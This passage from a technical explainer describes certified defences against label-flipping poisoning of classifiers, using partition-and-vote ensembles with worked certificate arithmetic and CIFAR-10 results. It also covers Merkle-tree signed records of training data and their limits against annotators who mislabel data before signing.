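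The defences so far find some wrong labels and miss others, without guaranteeing the result. A certified defence guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a stated number of training samples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by dividing the training set into *k* separate parts, training one classifier on each part, and letting the classifiers vote. A flipped label lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

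Suppose that 180 of 250 classifiers call a picture a truck, 60 call it a car, and no other class has more votes than "car". Each flip can at most turn one vote for "truck" into a vote for "car", which shrinks the lead of 120 by two. The number of flips that the answer is certain to survive is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

or 60 in this case. (If the rule for ties favours "car", it is 59.) The number can never exceed half the number of classifiers. For one particular error the guarantee may be stronger, because an attacker who needs the answer "car" must overcome the lead over "car", even if some other class is the runner-up.

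The guarantee also applies to data that may already be poisoned. If the vote on that data has a certificate of 60 flips, and no more than 60 labels are wrong, clean data would have given the same answer. The developer still has to guess how many labels are wrong, and the answer from clean data could also be incorrect.

More parts allow larger guarantees but leave less data for each classifier. This shortage matters less in Levine and Feizi's method for attacks that can change only labels. Because the images can be trusted in such attacks, the method first trains a network on all of them without labels. Each classifier then only has to learn how its own labels match that network's features. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The median is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

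| Parts | Accuracy, labels attacked | Median label flips | Accuracy, anything attacked | Median insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 44.5% | not reached |

If the attacker can also alter pictures, the guarantees become tiny and accuracy collapses. Even 392 flips are only 8% of a CIFAR-10 class, far below the 2,500 random flips needed under the majority rule for a well-separated class. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the certificate covers the worst possible choice of flips. It also treats each test image as if the attacker could choose every flip to target that image alone, but an attack on all trucks has to use the same flips for every truck.

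Levine and Feizi certified a median of 176 label flips on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, which is about a fifth of the roughly 900 training images in an average class. They report only totals over all classes, but a developer could use the same certificates to find the share of truck test images that are certain to be classified correctly after a given number of flips. That share would be a guaranteed minimum for truck recall.

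For a rare class, that minimum would probably be low. If 182 trucks are scattered at random over 250 parts, about 120 parts contain no trucks. The classifiers trained on those parts can't vote "truck", so "truck" gets at most about 130 votes. If the other 120 all go to "car", the guarantee covers about five flips. Goldblum and colleagues point out that voting defences assume the poisoned samples are few compared with the whole dataset. Among thousands of recordings, 48 flips meet that assumption, even though they affect a quarter of the trucks.

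Later work gets stronger guarantees from the same votes. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, add a second round in which every classifier chooses between the two leading classes, which raised the share of certified correct answers by up to 3 or 4 points. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, do not assume that one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. They calculate how many flips it would take to change each classifier's vote, then find the fewest total flips that would change the result.

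Suppose eight of ten classifiers vote "truck" and two vote "car", and "car" wins ties. The attacker has to change three votes. Under the old assumption that one flip can change a vote, this takes three flips, so the prediction is guaranteed to withstand two. If the three weakest "truck" classifiers need 20, 25 and 30 flips, the attacker needs 75, and the guarantee rises to 74.

With this method, 10 parts certified a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data could still certify some test images against 1,000 flips, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether splitting the data helps. Using few parts should also be much better for rare classes, since 182 trucks split into 10 parts leave about 18 for each classifier. However, they don't report results by class. Their certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and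 are approximate for real ones, though the approximation improves with width. The certificates also depend on settings that limit each label's influence, which can reduce accuracy on clean data.

Splitting labels still has drawbacks when they are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Extra training steps brought clean accuracy back to between 70% and 80%. But the smaller datasets had too few parts to certify much against even one poisoned label or link when the attacker could change both.

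### Signed records of the data

A developer can also try to make sure that nobody changes the labels between annotation and training. Dahme proposes computing a cryptographic hash for every recording from its identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound file and spectrogram. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the input changes. The system then hashes these codes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single code represents the whole dataset. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Whoever produced the data signs the final code, and the training program recomputes it and stops if the result differs from the signed code.

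Changing one label changes the final code, so this check catches one flip as surely as 2,500. It is also the only defence discussed here that works equally well for rare and common classes. Checking a single recording out of 9,600 takes only about 14 hashes. Dahme recommends a signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers, because records of training data may have to stay trustworthy for a decade or more. In the paper's only test, the program rejects an altered label file.

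A signature shows that the data haven't changed since someone signed them, not that the labels were right at the time. Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a corrupt annotation company and a malicious insider. If an annotator relabels 48 trucks before anyone computes a hash, the hash will still match and training will go ahead. The claim that such records are among "the only reliable defenses" is therefore true only for tampering after signing. Signing helps even less in federated learning, where the server never receives the labels.

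If a check on independent data shows that the classifier mistakes trucks for cars, the developer can use signed records to trace the mislabelled trucks to one annotator and review everything else that person labelled. To catch the flips before training, a second annotator has to label some of the same recordings without seeing the first one's answers. Trucks relabelled as cars will be among the recordings labelled "car", but a random sample of those would contain very few of them. If 48 of roughly 5,700 training recordings labelled "car" are trucks, the second annotator would have to check about 350 to have a 95% chance of hearing at least one.
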